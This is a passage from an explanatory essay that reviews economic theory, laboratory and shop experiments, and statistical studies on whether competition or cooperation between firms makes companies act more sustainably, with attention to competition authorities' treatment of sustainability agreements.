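Schinkel told the Commission that the result holds even if companies are "altruistic". But that depends on what they are altruistic about. A manager who minds how much the whole industry pollutes is also pleased when a rival cleans up, so her preference works like a spillover. In the example, an agreement between two such managers raises sustainability if each values a unit from either firm at more than about 14.5, a quarter of what the unit earns the firm that provides it. *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Gomez Martinez,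 Onderstal and Schinkel, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on how people actually choose.

In the example, the best level for firms and buyers together is 50, nearly twice what competition achieves, even before counting any benefit to outsiders. Schinkel and Treuren's remedy for this shortfall is a legal minimum that leaves competition intact. A law requiring 33.3, the level reached by the output agreement, would leave buyers with a gain of 4,267 instead of 2,963. Each firm would earn 1,733 instead of 1,852, so firms would be unlikely to volunteer for it. Schinkel and Treuren reported in *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that a law always does better in this sense than an output agreement that reaches the same level. A government may lack the information to choose a good standard, as Schinkel and Spiegel acknowledge, but an authority approving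 an agreement needs much of the same information.

### How a minimum can become a ceiling

Schinkel doubted that firms in the Commission's safe harbour would use their freedom to exceed a common standard. In his *Response to the public consultation*, he called exceeding the standard "sustainability cartel defection" and argued that firms that wanted to go further would not have formed the agreement.

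Suppose the two firms adopt a minimum standard of 19.0. If one firm quietly goes up to 27.9, its profit rises from 1,905 to 1,961, while its rival's falls to 1,793. If the firms competed only once, each would exceed the standard, and both would end up back at 27.1.

Firms treat an agreed minimum as a maximum when they expect retaliation for exceeding it. If one firm's extra effort sets off full competition from the next year on, that firm gains about 56 once and loses about 55 in every later year. It will keep to the minimum if it values next year's profit a little over half as much as this year's. Retaliation sustains a weak agreement here by the same mechanism that can sustain a strong one in a prisoner's dilemma.

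In an appendix, Schinkel and Spiegel note that if firms choose their sustainability once and for all, they cannot punish each other later, so an agreement on it will not be self-enforcing. The danger should therefore be greater for packaging or ingredients, which a firm can change every season, than for the design of a plant that will run for thirty years. An authority should also be wary of a standard that hardly any participant exceeds, especially if some of them did better before it existed.

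### Agreements that raise the cost of each unit

Other economists have found reasons why firms might agree to do more even without a spillover. Van Moer (2024), in *Horizontal agreements about the use of a natural resource*, assumed that buyers do not care about the environment and that firms set their own prices. The firms may agree only to limit their use of a natural resource, such as a rare mineral in smartphones, and the agreement is enforceable.

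A firm acting alone uses the cheapest mix of inputs, so a small move away from that mix barely raises its total cost. But if the agreement limits the total amount of the mineral, each additional phone needs more of a costly substitute. This raises marginal cost, the cost of making one more phone, so every firm charges more and profits go up. In general, the agreement has to raise marginal cost by more than it raises average cost. If it does, firms will voluntarily agree on a stricter limit than they would choose alone.

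Whether it does depends on how the firms word the agreement:

| Hypothetical agreement | Would firms use it to do more? |
|---|---|
| Smartphone makers cap their total use of a rare mineral | Yes |
| Drinks makers cap the water used per litre of product | Only if doubling all inputs less than doubles output |
| Airlines set a minimum of renewable fuel per passenger-mile | Only if doubling all inputs more than doubles output |
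| Fashion companies cap the percentage of new fabric | No |
| Shipping companies tax their own emissions and share out the money | No |

A fashion company can meet a percentage target and still expand by buying more of both kinds of fabric in the same proportion. The target therefore doesn't raise the cost of the last garment enough to lift prices, and the companies gain nothing by tightening it. The CMA's 2023 guidance gives targets for sustainable materials in fashion as an example of cooperation that is unlikely to harm competition. On Van Moer's analysis, most such targets would probably achieve little. A welfare standard for each chicken resembles the limit on water per litre. That kind of limit works only while firms cannot easily expand, which is mainly in the short run.

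Hirose, Lee and Matsumura (2020), in *Noncooperative and Cooperative Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility*, reached a similar result for firms that commit to emissions caps. When firms compete by choosing output, an industry association that maximises joint profit adopts caps because they weaken competition, but no firm adopts one on its own. When firms compete on price, they adopt caps without an association.

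Inderst and Spiegel (2022), among others, study agreements that shift costs between fixed and marginal costs. Suppose the two competing firms from before could each adopt a cleaner process that adds 1 to the cost of each unit and saves 51 in fixed costs. A firm that adopts it alone loses about 3, while its rival gains about 14. If both adopt it, each gains about 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with a first-mover disadvantage that arises without any spillover of reputation or taste. The extra profit comes from weaker competition between the firms. Together they gain about 21 while buyers lose about 61, so the agreement would be worth having only if the cleaner process spared the public at least 40 of harm.

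The same logic can favour a dirty technology. Wind and solar plants are expensive to build and cheap to run, so power companies that agreed on their technology for this reason would keep using coal. Van Moer warns that firms choose the type and strictness of a limit for its effect on prices, which may be unrelated to the damage the resource does. A limit on the resource still cuts its use by more than a price-fixing agreement that leads to the same prices.

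Agreements to withdraw a cheap, dirty product also raise prices for more buyers than their supporters tend to admit. Schinkel pointed out to the Commission that the cheap version holds down the price of the greener one, so people who were already buying the greener product also pay more once the cheap one is gone.

### The lawyers' case and the assumptions behind the dispute

Schinkel and colleagues list Simon Holmes's *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law* (2020) among the works in favor of taking sustainability into account in competition policy. Dolmans also favors this. The American Bar Association's Antitrust Law Section (2021) told the Greek competition authority that companies often gain an advantage by becoming greener alone, but may need to work with competitors on large problems such as pollution or deforestation. Lawyers who want competition policy to consider sustainability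 also tend to doubt that regulation will arrive in time.

Schinkel and Treuren accept that competing firms do too little about unpriced costs. But they argue in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that market power gives firms no reason to take those costs into account. This is a strong reply to the general claim that big social problems need collaboration, because a group of four supermarkets bears hardly more of the cost of a chicken's suffering than one supermarket does.

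Schinkel and Spiegel's model is a weaker reply to Dolmans's point that a green firm loses customers to dirtier rivals, because it rules that situation out. The model has a single representative buyer who values sustainability at more than it adds to the cost of a unit, so a firm that goes green alone always gains sales. If the added cost is higher than the added value, as with chicken that costs €2 more and is worth €1.20 more to the buyer, firms in the model invest nothing, with or without an agreement. Some real shoppers would pay the extra €2 and others would leave, and a model with one buyer cannot show what a supermarket loses when its customers split this way.

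The model also assumes that firms can improve in tiny steps, the first of which is almost free. Some firm will always take that step, so competition may deliver too little improvement but always delivers some. In the norm model of Inderst and colleagues, going green has a fixed cost that a firm must pay in full, and it is possible that no firm does so. Schinkel and Spiegel's results therefore fit gradual improvements better, such as using slightly less packaging each year, than an all-or-nothing refit.

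An authority can investigate the facts behind these differences in a particular industry. It could start by asking the firms where their extra profit will come from, since they would not propose an agreement that made them poorer. They may be able to point to a shared cost, a spillover or a law they hope to avoid. If they cannot, the likely remaining sources in the models are spending less on sustainability and charging customers more.

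## Experiments in laboratories and shops

Experimenters have studied a belief behind the first-mover argument, that competition stops people from acting as responsibly as they otherwise would. Economists who build models assume how much shoppers and managers care about harm to others, but experimenters can observe how much people care by seeing whether they give up money or keep it.

### Whether competition makes people behave worse

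In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for every mouse a participant saved. According to a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), several hundred people took part. Some decided alone, while others could trade, either as one buyer and one seller or in a larger group, and each completed trade resulted in a mouse being killed.

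People in both markets were substantially more willing to let a mouse die than people who decided alone. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) noted that sellers in the larger market asked for only €5. When the experimenters replaced the mice with credit at a local shop, being in a market made little difference. Falk suggested that traders in a large market excuse themselves by thinking that if they don't buy or sell, someone else will. A supermarket manager could excuse selling ordinary chicken in the same way.

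But these traders had no responsible way to trade, and could save a mouse only by refusing every offer. Bartling and Weber (2013) raised this objection, noting that real firms can often make a less harmful but more expensive version of a product. They added such a version to a laboratory market in Switzerland, then repeated the experiment in China with a colleague. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao 2015) reports the combined results.

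Each Swiss market had six firms, five customers and five bystanders, who kept their roles for 24 rounds. A firm could offer an "unfair" product, which cost nothing to make but took 60 units of money from a bystander, or a "fair" one, which cost 10 and harmed nobody. Either was worth 50 to a customer. About 45% of the products sold were fair, though none would have been if everyone had been selfish. The share held steady from round to round.

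Fair products cost 10 units more to make but sold for only about 5 units more, so a firm earned about 5 units less on each fair sale. Many participants repeatedly accepted this small first-mover disadvantage.

Adding more firms to the market lowered prices but, if anything, slightly raised the share of fair products. Bartling and Weber suggest that customers who pay less can better afford to be generous. In a later experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber, giving customers higher incomes raised the share of responsible purchases, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a sustainability agreement that raises prices will somewhat reduce the customer generosity it depends on.

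Swiss participants who made the same choices outside a market spared the bystander only slightly more often than customers did. In China, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014) found more harmful trade and a much larger gap between market and individual choices, so the Swiss result may not hold elsewhere. However, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a successful 2019 replication of the Swiss result. In that replication, it made little difference whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread over many.

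In another set of experiments in both countries, participants traded more fair products after discussing the issue publicly, according to the German science news service idw. This bears on indispensability, because a public debate restricts competition less than an agreement does. However, discussion had no effect when participants could avoid it, as most shoppers can.

Because earlier results were so mixed, Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). They ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned 18,123 participants among them. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival, which gave them a reason to cheat. In another, participants competed for £10 at a tedious task and then decided how much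 of 50p to give to charity.

Overall, competition worsened behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person under competition behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of people who faced no competition. Results varied far more between designs than chance would explain. A single experiment of this size and kind could plausibly show anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

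Neither the mouse experiment nor the Swiss one can therefore support a general claim about markets. Cheating on a puzzle is also very different from deciding which chicken to stock. Even if competition did make firms behave much worse, they would not necessarily behave better once they were allowed to agree.

### Firms that may agree on what to sell

Gomez Martinez and colleagues tested that directly in three experiments with 368 students in Amsterdam. Two participants played firms and a third played the customer. The fair product cost 15 francs to make, the unfair one cost nothing, and either was worth 80 francs to the customer (10 francs were worth €1). In the first and third experiments, each unfair sale took 70 francs from a fourth participant. In the second, the experimenters bought €7 less in carbon offsets for each unfair sale.

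Each firm chose its product, saw the other firm's choice and then set a price. The computer formed new groups after every round, so firms could not build a reputation or punish a rival later.

In the coordination treatment of the first two experiments, the firms began by bargaining over which product each would sell. One firm proposed a combination, which could be both fair, both unfair or one of each. The other could accept it or reply with a proposal of its own. The firms had to keep to any proposal they accepted, and if they rejected both, each chose its product alone. They could not agree on prices or send each other messages. In the third experiment, they could only vote on whether both would sell the fair product, and they were bound to do so only if both voted in favour.

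| Experiment | Could firms coordinate? | Fair product sold | Both firms offered fair | Both offered unfair | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm to a participant | No | 65% | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| | Yes | 64% | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| 2. Carbon offsets | No | 35% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| | Yes | 35% | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| 3. Vote on both selling fair | No | 71% | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| | Yes | 65% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

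Coordination did not significantly change how often the fair product sold in any of the experiments. This result supports neither the first-mover argument nor Schinkel and Spiegel's prediction that firms would use an agreement to do less. Coordination mainly made the two firms more alike. In the first experiment, it was more common for both firms to sell the fair product when they could coordinate, but also for both to sell the unfair one, which left the customer with no responsible choice.

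The third experiment should worry an authority that plans to permit only green agreements. The firms had no way to agree on the unfair product, yet the share of rounds in which both sold it rose from 13% to 20%. More than half the votes failed, and these failures may have caused the rise, since a firm that had voted in favour then knew that its rival had voted against. Gomez Martinez and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

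The theory behind the experiments predicted that coordination would help only where neither firm cared about the harm. Two such firms would agree that one of them should sell a fair product, because firms with different products have less reason to undercut each other. Among pairs of completely selfish participants in the first experiment, coordination raised the fair share of sales from about 20% to 63%. But there were only 48 such rounds, and the published figures for them are inconsistent. The paper reports that 80% of these pairs offered one fair and one unfair product and that none offered two fair products, which would make 40% of their offers fair, but it gives that figure as 60%. In the second experiment, coordination did not lead selfish pairs to offer different products.

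The statistical tests do not fully account for participants meeting repeatedly within groups of six or eight, where they could influence one another. Gomez Martinez and colleagues note that a correction would make the tests more conservative, and so would only reinforce the finding of no overall effect. By the same reasoning, it would weaken the evidence that coordination produced more all-unfair pairs. A lack of significance also does not prove that there was no effect, and a fall of six percentage points, as in the third experiment, would matter in a real market.

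A bigger limitation is that the experiment does not reproduce the first-mover disadvantage. Suppose, as Gomez Martinez and colleagues do in one illustration, that customers value avoiding the harm at anywhere from 0 to 50 francs, with all values equally likely. In their model, if neither firm cares about the harm, a firm that alone sells the fair product can expect to earn about 16 francs and its rival about 9. If both sell the same product, whether fair or unfair, they undercut each other until neither earns anything.

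So in theory a selfish firm does best when it is the only one selling the fair product, and two firms gain no money by both selling it, which is very different from a prisoner's dilemma. Actual profits were less favourable to the fair firm than the model predicts, but they did not show a clear first-mover disadvantage. In the second experiment, a firm facing an unfair rival earned 5.0 francs on average if it sold the fair product and 4.8 if it sold the unfair one.

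The results are good evidence against the broad claim that firms become more responsible once they are allowed to cooperate. They provide little evidence about industries where every firm would profit from a joint switch.

### Shoppers and the price of fair-trade coffee

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira observed customers who did not know they were in an experiment. They worked with 26 New England stores of an American supermarket chain, which sold coffee beans from self-service bins. The chain's two best-selling certified coffees were French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99.

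To measure the label's effect, each store put a Fair Trade label on both bins for four weeks. For another four weeks, it used a label that looked the same but carried only the supplier's brand name. Half the stores started with one label and half with the other. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10%, with an estimated increase of 8% for the French Roast and 13% for the blend.

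The stores then raised both prices by $1 for four weeks, with a sign explaining that the higher price supported Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast were 2% above their usual level, though the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%. Sales of the blend fell by 30%.

Past sales help to interpret these numbers. When the chain had changed coffee prices without mentioning Fair Trade, a 1% change in price had moved sales by about 4% in the opposite direction. At that rate, a rise of $1 would have cut sales of the French Roast by about a third and sales of the blend by slightly more. The French Roast buyers therefore seem to have paid the extra dollar for the sake of Fair Trade. The buyers who stayed with the blend probably did not, since about as many would have stayed without the label. (The comparison is rough, because the earlier changes were short promotions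 that lowered the price.)

Many of the customers the blend lost seem to have switched to the only other coffee at $10.99, whose sales rose by about 16%, though this estimate is imprecise too. Total sales of coffee from the bins did not fall, so there is no sign that people left the shop. A supermarket that puts a responsible product beside the ordinary one may therefore risk little. The coffee experiment did not test the case that the first-mover argument concerns, in which a supermarket removes the ordinary product, as Lidl did with its bananas.

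The experiment also shows a case where competitors did not need an agreement. Certified growers received about 20 cents a pound above the market price, far less than the $1 that the stores added, and the chain had not been charging extra for certified coffee. Since the label alone raised sales by a tenth, the chain had a commercial reason to use it whatever its competitors did. The extra cost of higher-welfare chicken is a much larger part of the price, so shoppers may not react the same way.

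In an earlier experiment, *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth labelled towels and candles in a New York shop with information about working conditions and found that the label had a substantial positive effect. In the coffee study, Hiscox and his co-authors criticise the New York design because it could not separate the label's effect from other differences between the products or changes over time. They avoid this problem by comparing the same coffees in the same stores under both labels.

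There is also some evidence that laboratory behaviour carries over to real products. Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler (2024), cited by Gomez Martinez and colleagues, found that people who acted responsibly in experimental markets also preferred a fair-trade chocolate bar to a conventional one.

### Why people promise more than they pay

Shoppers appear more generous in surveys. In a 1999 survey cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, 76% of Americans said they would pay $25 instead of $20 for a garment certified as not made in a sweatshop. In a 2006 survey, more than three quarters of coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar extra. Yet a few years later, Fair Trade coffee had only slightly more than 3% of the American retail market.

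That comparison exaggerates the gap, because people can only buy what their local shops sell. The blend gives a fairer comparison, because its buyers actually had to pay a dollar more and could read on a sign what the dollar was for. They reacted much as they would have to any other price rise.

Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people answer surveys partly to make a good impression, which they can do without spending any money. A survey also draws attention to one feature of a product, while a shopper in a hurry is thinking about taste and price and may never notice the label. Even if she notices it, she may not believe it, since she can't tell from the coffee how the farmer was treated. Shoppers may also free-ride, because someone who says she would pay a dollar more may mean that she would like everyone to pay it.

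The Amsterdam experiments help distinguish between these explanations. Before the market game, each student made ten choices between money for herself and money for someone else. Gomez Martinez and colleagues used these choices to predict how often students playing customers would avoid harming the bystander when they had to choose between their own gain and the bystander's. They predicted 44% in the first experiment and observed 47%. The figures were 25% and 21% in the second experiment, and 52% and 47% in the third.

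The students behaved less responsibly than predicted in two of the three experiments, but only slightly. This suggests that being in a market explains little of the difference between what people tell a survey and what they buy. Having to pay probably explains more. The sums were tiny, though, and the students knew that researchers were recording their choices, so some may have wanted to make a good impression in both parts.

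If surveys overstate willingness to pay, customers will leave a responsible firm sooner than its market research suggests. That supports the second and third steps of the first-mover argument, but it also makes it harder for firms to show that consumers receive a fair share. An authority that relies on hypothetical choices, as the ACM did for chicken, will overestimate both how well a firm could do alone and how much buyers would gain from an agreement.

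A free-riding shopper's purchases understate how much she would gain from an agreement. Shop experiments can't detect this because each customer still decides alone. Researchers could instead ask people to vote on whether everyone in a group, themselves included, should pay more, and then collect the money.

The average willingness to pay is also a poor guide to a firm's losses. If half of a shop's customers would pay €4 extra for better chicken and half would pay nothing, the average of €2 would cover an extra cost of €2, but a shop that sold only the better chicken could still lose half its chicken buyers. The coffee experiment found a similar divide between people who bought the cheapest coffee and people who did not.

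### From students and shoppers to an industry

Most of the people who played firms in Amsterdam were undergraduates. Gomez Martinez and colleagues point out that professionals often behave much like students in experiments, which may well be true when both face the same choice. But a student who sells the fair product gives up a euro or so of her own money, while a manager gives up money that belongs to the company's owners, who can replace her.

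Laboratory firms also can't go bankrupt. Every participant began each round with the same 70 francs, however generous she had been in the previous round. In a real industry, a company that earns less than its rivals year after year will have less to invest and may have to close. These experiments can therefore show that some people will accept a loss to act responsibly, but not that their firms would survive it.

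In Amsterdam, the computer held both firms to any agreement they accepted. This was a reasonable simplification for finding out what firms would agree to, but it left out the temptation to cheat and the threat of retaliation. Real negotiators could also discuss prices, even if the law forbade it.

The coffee experiment used real shoppers and real money, but it changed only two products for a few weeks. Other chains had little time to respond by cutting prices or introducing their own labels. A label may also attract fewer extra customers once every shop has one.

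Two further experiments would test the argument more directly. In the laboratory, researchers could set the payoffs so that a firm loses money if it switches to the fair product alone but both firms gain if they switch together, and then compare a loose promise with a binding agreement. In shops, a large chain could stop selling the ordinary product in randomly chosen stores, some with a competitor nearby and some without, and record everything that its regular customers buy. The first-mover argument predicts that customers would do the rest of their weekly shopping elsewhere, so the chain would lose sales in the stores with a competitor nearby.

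## Statistical studies of competition and responsible conduct

If competition keeps companies from acting responsibly, they should behave worse when they gain rivals and better when they lose them. Economists have tested this prediction using company records, and much of their evidence suggests the opposite. Schinkel and Treuren concluded in *Green antitrust* (2021) that the economic evidence so far favours "more, not less, competition" as the way to make firms more sustainable.

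However, comparing industries with many firms to industries with few can mislead. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, gives the example of chief executives who think long-term, who may prefer industries with little competition and may also spend more on social causes. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a company may use good works to discourage new rivals. The most convincing studies therefore use changes in competition that the companies did not cause.

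### Tariff cuts in American manufacturing

Flammer studied 34 large cuts in US import tariffs in the 1990s, which exposed American manufacturers to cheaper foreign goods. On average, the cuts halved the tariff in the affected industry, from 2.6% to 1.3%. She compared 254 companies in these industries with 254 similar companies in industries that had no large cut.

She measured responsibility by counting the strengths that the investment adviser KLD had credited to each company, for instance in employee relations, product quality or the environment. Companies averaged 1.75 strengths before the cuts. In the three years afterwards, those facing new competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the others, an increase of 18% to 23%. The effect was more than twice as large for companies that sell to consumers as for those that sell to other businesses.

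Employees and customers received most of the benefit. Strengths related to the environment made up about a sixth of the increase, and strengths related to society at large did not increase. The first-mover argument, by contrast, mostly concerns practices that benefit outsiders.

Politicians might have cut tariffs in industries that were about to change anyway, but Flammer found similar results when she kept only cuts made under large multilateral trade agreements, which are harder for lobbyists to influence. The index is a bigger weakness because it omits the concerns KLD recorded about each company. Flammer left these out because other researchers had questioned whether subtracting them gives a valid measure. A company that opened a nursery for its employees' children and polluted more would therefore have scored higher.

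Fernández-Kranz and Santaló reported in 2010 that companies in less concentrated industries were more socially responsible. They measured concentration by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. On a scale of 0 to 100, a monopoly scores 100 and four equal firms score 25. Flammer considers their finding consistent with hers, but warns that such a correlation does not establish a cause.

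### Clean patents in the car industry

In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) asked whether carmakers and their suppliers develop cleaner technology to escape price competition. Two firms with equally clean cars undercut each other, while a firm with a cleaner car can charge more if buyers care about the environment. In their model, competition and environmental concern therefore strengthen each other's effect on the development of clean technology.

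Aghion and colleagues studied 7,060 firms that had patented car technology, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They counted patents for electric and hydrogen cars as clean, and those for combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure the public's willingness to pay for environmental protection through taxes, prices or income. They then gave each firm a weighted average of these attitudes, based on where it had filed patents in earlier decades. They did the same for competition, which they inferred from how far firms could raise prices above costs.

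Clean patents grew 16% faster relative to dirty ones at firms whose exposure to green attitudes was one standard deviation higher, and 20% faster if competition was also one standard deviation stronger. Competition by itself made no clear difference with all the controls included. The estimate is a rise of 1%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 7% to a rise of 9%.

The same estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition shifts patenting towards clean technology by about 5% where attitudes are one standard deviation greener than average, but towards dirty technology by about 3% where they are one standard deviation less green. Both estimates are imprecise. The combination of green attitudes and competition seems to have worked mainly by reducing dirty patents, since its effect on the number of clean patents was too small to distinguish from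 zero.

A successful patent gives its owner market power, so innovation could affect measured competition as well as respond to it. To reduce this problem, Aghion and colleagues estimated the competition each firm faced from firms outside its own narrow sector. They also controlled for fuel prices and environmental policy, although other national trends could still have influenced both attitudes and patents. Patents also do not measure emissions. Competition makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them, and in the model total pollution can rise even as technology improves.

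The clean share of patents rose by 35 percentage points between the two periods. Aghion and colleagues attribute about 20 of those points to a doubling of fuel prices, and find that changes in attitudes and competition together slightly lowered the share. They calculate that plausible future increases in both could have the same effect as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide.

### Competition laws across countries

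Researchers can also study what happens when governments make their competition laws stricter. In *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020) followed about 1,800 manufacturing companies in 47 countries from 2002 to 2015. They combined ratings of each company's social and environmental conduct with an index of how strict each country's competition law was.

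When the index rose by one standard deviation, the average company's rating rose by about 5 points, from an average of 54. The effect was roughly twice as large in countries where people told the World Values Survey that they prioritized matters such as the environment and a more humane society. It was not significant in the remaining countries.

A government that tightens its competition law may be changing other laws too. In the published version, *Competition laws, ownership, and corporate social responsibility* (2022), Ding and colleagues controlled for national rules on corporate responsibility, and the estimate changed very little, but they could not rule out the effects of every other reform. The ratings also partly reflect paperwork, because a company earns credit for having a responsibility committee and publishing a report.

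Companies improved less in response if they had trouble raising money or had hedge funds or private equity firms among their large shareholders. Responsible conduct often costs money now and pays off later, if at all, so a company may be unable to afford it even when it would be profitable in the long run. This is a plausible reason for a firm not to move first, but cheaper finance would address it more directly than an agreement with competitors.

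### Pollution from factories

*The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) used five years of data from thousands of industrial facilities. Each one-point fall in the concentration index was associated with a fall of nearly 2% in a facility's toxic releases.

Some of the fall in each factory's releases could come from lower output. Suppose an industry of four equal firms, each with one factory, gains a fifth firm of the same size. The index falls from 25 to 20, so the estimate implies that each factory releases nearly 10% less. But if the industry's total sales stay the same, each factory also makes 20% less, so its releases per unit rise. The industry's total releases would rise too, although Simon and Prince found no evidence that competition increased total pollution. Their finding doesn't show how much of the fall at each factory reflects cleaner production.

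An industry can also become cleaner on average because its dirtiest plants close. Holladay (2010), in *Are Exporters Mother Nature's Best Friends?*, followed plants from 1990 to 2006 and found that import competition was associated with the closure of the smallest, most pollution-intensive ones. These closures may benefit the environment, but they do not mean that the surviving firms behave more responsibly.

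Other results are less favourable to competition. *Competition, Chromium, and Contracts* reports that competition for US government contracts by itself had a negligible effect on contractors' total releases of chromium, a toxic metal. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* reports that Chinese companies facing more competition had worse environmental performance. It concludes that Chinese firms largely cannot escape competition by being greener than their rivals.

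### When customers want the rules broken

The best evidence that competition can make conduct worse comes from garages that test vehicle emissions. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, and most stations also repair cars. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, so an honest station risked losing repair work worth far more than the test fee.

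After allowing for differences in model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars fail, roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

Stations choose where to open, so busy areas might have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues addressed this using a difference in the test rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking its systems. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier may pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars may have only one, so the trick is harder with newer cars. If competition encourages cheating, it should affect the older cars more.

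| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |

The contrast between older and newer cars is hard to explain unless mechanics were cheating. New stations, which had yet to win regular customers, responded most strongly to competition. Stations did not become more lenient with owners of luxury cars, who are less inclined to shop around.

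Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities, have no customers to lose. They passed fewer vehicles, not more, when they had more neighbouring stations. This suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the controls do not capture, although a difference in this direction would tend to hide leniency at ordinary garages.

Because the price was fixed, stations could not attract drivers by charging less, and leniency was one of the few things they could offer. Competition might do less damage where firms can also compete on price, but Bennett and colleagues cite similar findings from other markets. Competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, and credit ratings became more generous after a third agency entered the market.

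Andrei Shleifer made the general case in a 2004 article, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* One of his examples, as Ding and colleagues summarise it, is child labour. If some firms hire children to cut their costs, other firms must do the same or risk going out of business. Even managers who hate the practice have to match their rivals' prices. This reverses the first-mover argument, because the irresponsible firm moves first and gains by it.

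Shleifer describes a pressure that certainly exists, but not how strong it is compared with competition's other effects. Flammer cites research suggesting that openness to trade may reduce child labour. This is consistent with Shleifer's argument, since trade can also raise parents' incomes, which makes them less likely to send their children to work. But it means nobody can infer the overall effect of competition from undercutting alone.

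### What customers value and can see

Most of these results make sense if competition makes firms work harder to provide what their customers will reward. A car buyer who cares about the climate can see that a car is electric. A driver at a testing station wants a certificate and cares far less about cleaner air for the neighbours. In both cases, firms gave customers more of what they wanted when they faced more competitors.

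Several of the studies support this explanation by comparing customers who care more about responsible conduct with those who care less. Aghion and colleagues found that the effect of competition depended on environmental attitudes, and Ding and colleagues found that stricter competition law helped mainly where social norms favoured responsibility. Flammer found a larger effect among consumer-facing companies, which also fits, though she notes that the reason may simply be that these companies face cheaper foreign rivals.

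Customer demand explains the result on toxic releases less well, because few customers know what a factory releases. Simon and Prince's result may have more to do with efficiency or output. Competition can also fail to reward responsible conduct without punishing it. In Flammer's study, companies' strengths towards society at large neither increased nor fell. The emissions tests are the clearest case of punishment, since an honest station lost customers.

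Higher-welfare chicken lies somewhere in between. Shoppers can't see how a bird lived, but they can read a label, and the Fair Trade coffee experiment showed that some shoppers respond to labels. Competition would therefore encourage supermarkets to offer higher-welfare chicken alongside ordinary chicken. It gives them much less reason to stop selling ordinary chicken to people who want it, as the proposed agreement would have required.

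### More competition and permission to agree

Schinkel and Treuren used this kind of evidence in ProMarket to oppose exemptions for sustainability agreements. In *Competition and Sustainability*, a presentation to other economists, Schinkel (2022) listed the work of Flammer and of Aghion and colleagues as the empirical research on the subject. But these studies measure how firms respond to more or less competition in general, such as after a tariff cut. They do not show whether letting firms agree on one practice would make that practice more common, which is what competition authorities have to decide.

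A tariff cut brings in new rivals, who compete on both price and quality. A sustainability agreement usually binds existing firms on a single feature of the product and leaves them free to compete on price. The agreement could weaken their efforts on that feature, as Schinkel and Spiegel's model predicts, or lead them to make an improvement that none would make alone. Either outcome is compatible with Flammer's finding that companies do more to act responsibly when foreign goods become cheaper.

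The model behind the patent study makes the gap easier to see. Let *π* be the profit of a firm that has a cleaner car than its rival, which then earns nothing. If neither has the cleaner car, each earns (1 − Δ)*π*, where Δ measures competition. It runs from ½, when the firms collude perfectly on price, to 1, when they compete without restraint. A firm that can try to develop the cleaner car therefore stands to gain

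*π* − (1 − Δ)*π* = Δ*π*

and it invests in proportion to this gain. More competition means more clean research because it lowers what a firm earns if it fails to innovate.

In this model, "less competition" means collusion on price. Aghion and colleagues state in a footnote that the firms do not collude on research, which is the kind of agreement that an authority would be asked to permit. Their formulas nevertheless make it possible to work out what would happen if the firms did. Two firms that decided together would also count the profit that the rival loses, so their joint gain would be

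*π* − 2(1 − Δ)*π* = (2Δ − 1)*π*

When Δ is 0.75, a firm deciding alone would gain 0.75*π*, but the two firms together would gain only 0.5*π*, so an agreement would cut clean research by a third. An agreement would make no difference only when competition is fiercest, because the rival then has no profit left to lose. This result supports Schinkel's position, but it follows from the model's assumptions, and the patent data do not test it.

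The two models even give opposite results for collusion on price. In the car model, it reduces clean research because firms that fail to innovate share in the higher profits, whereas in Schinkel and Spiegel's model an agreement on output raises sustainability. Evidence that carmakers innovate more under competition therefore cannot confirm Schinkel and Spiegel's account of what firms do when they are allowed to make agreements.

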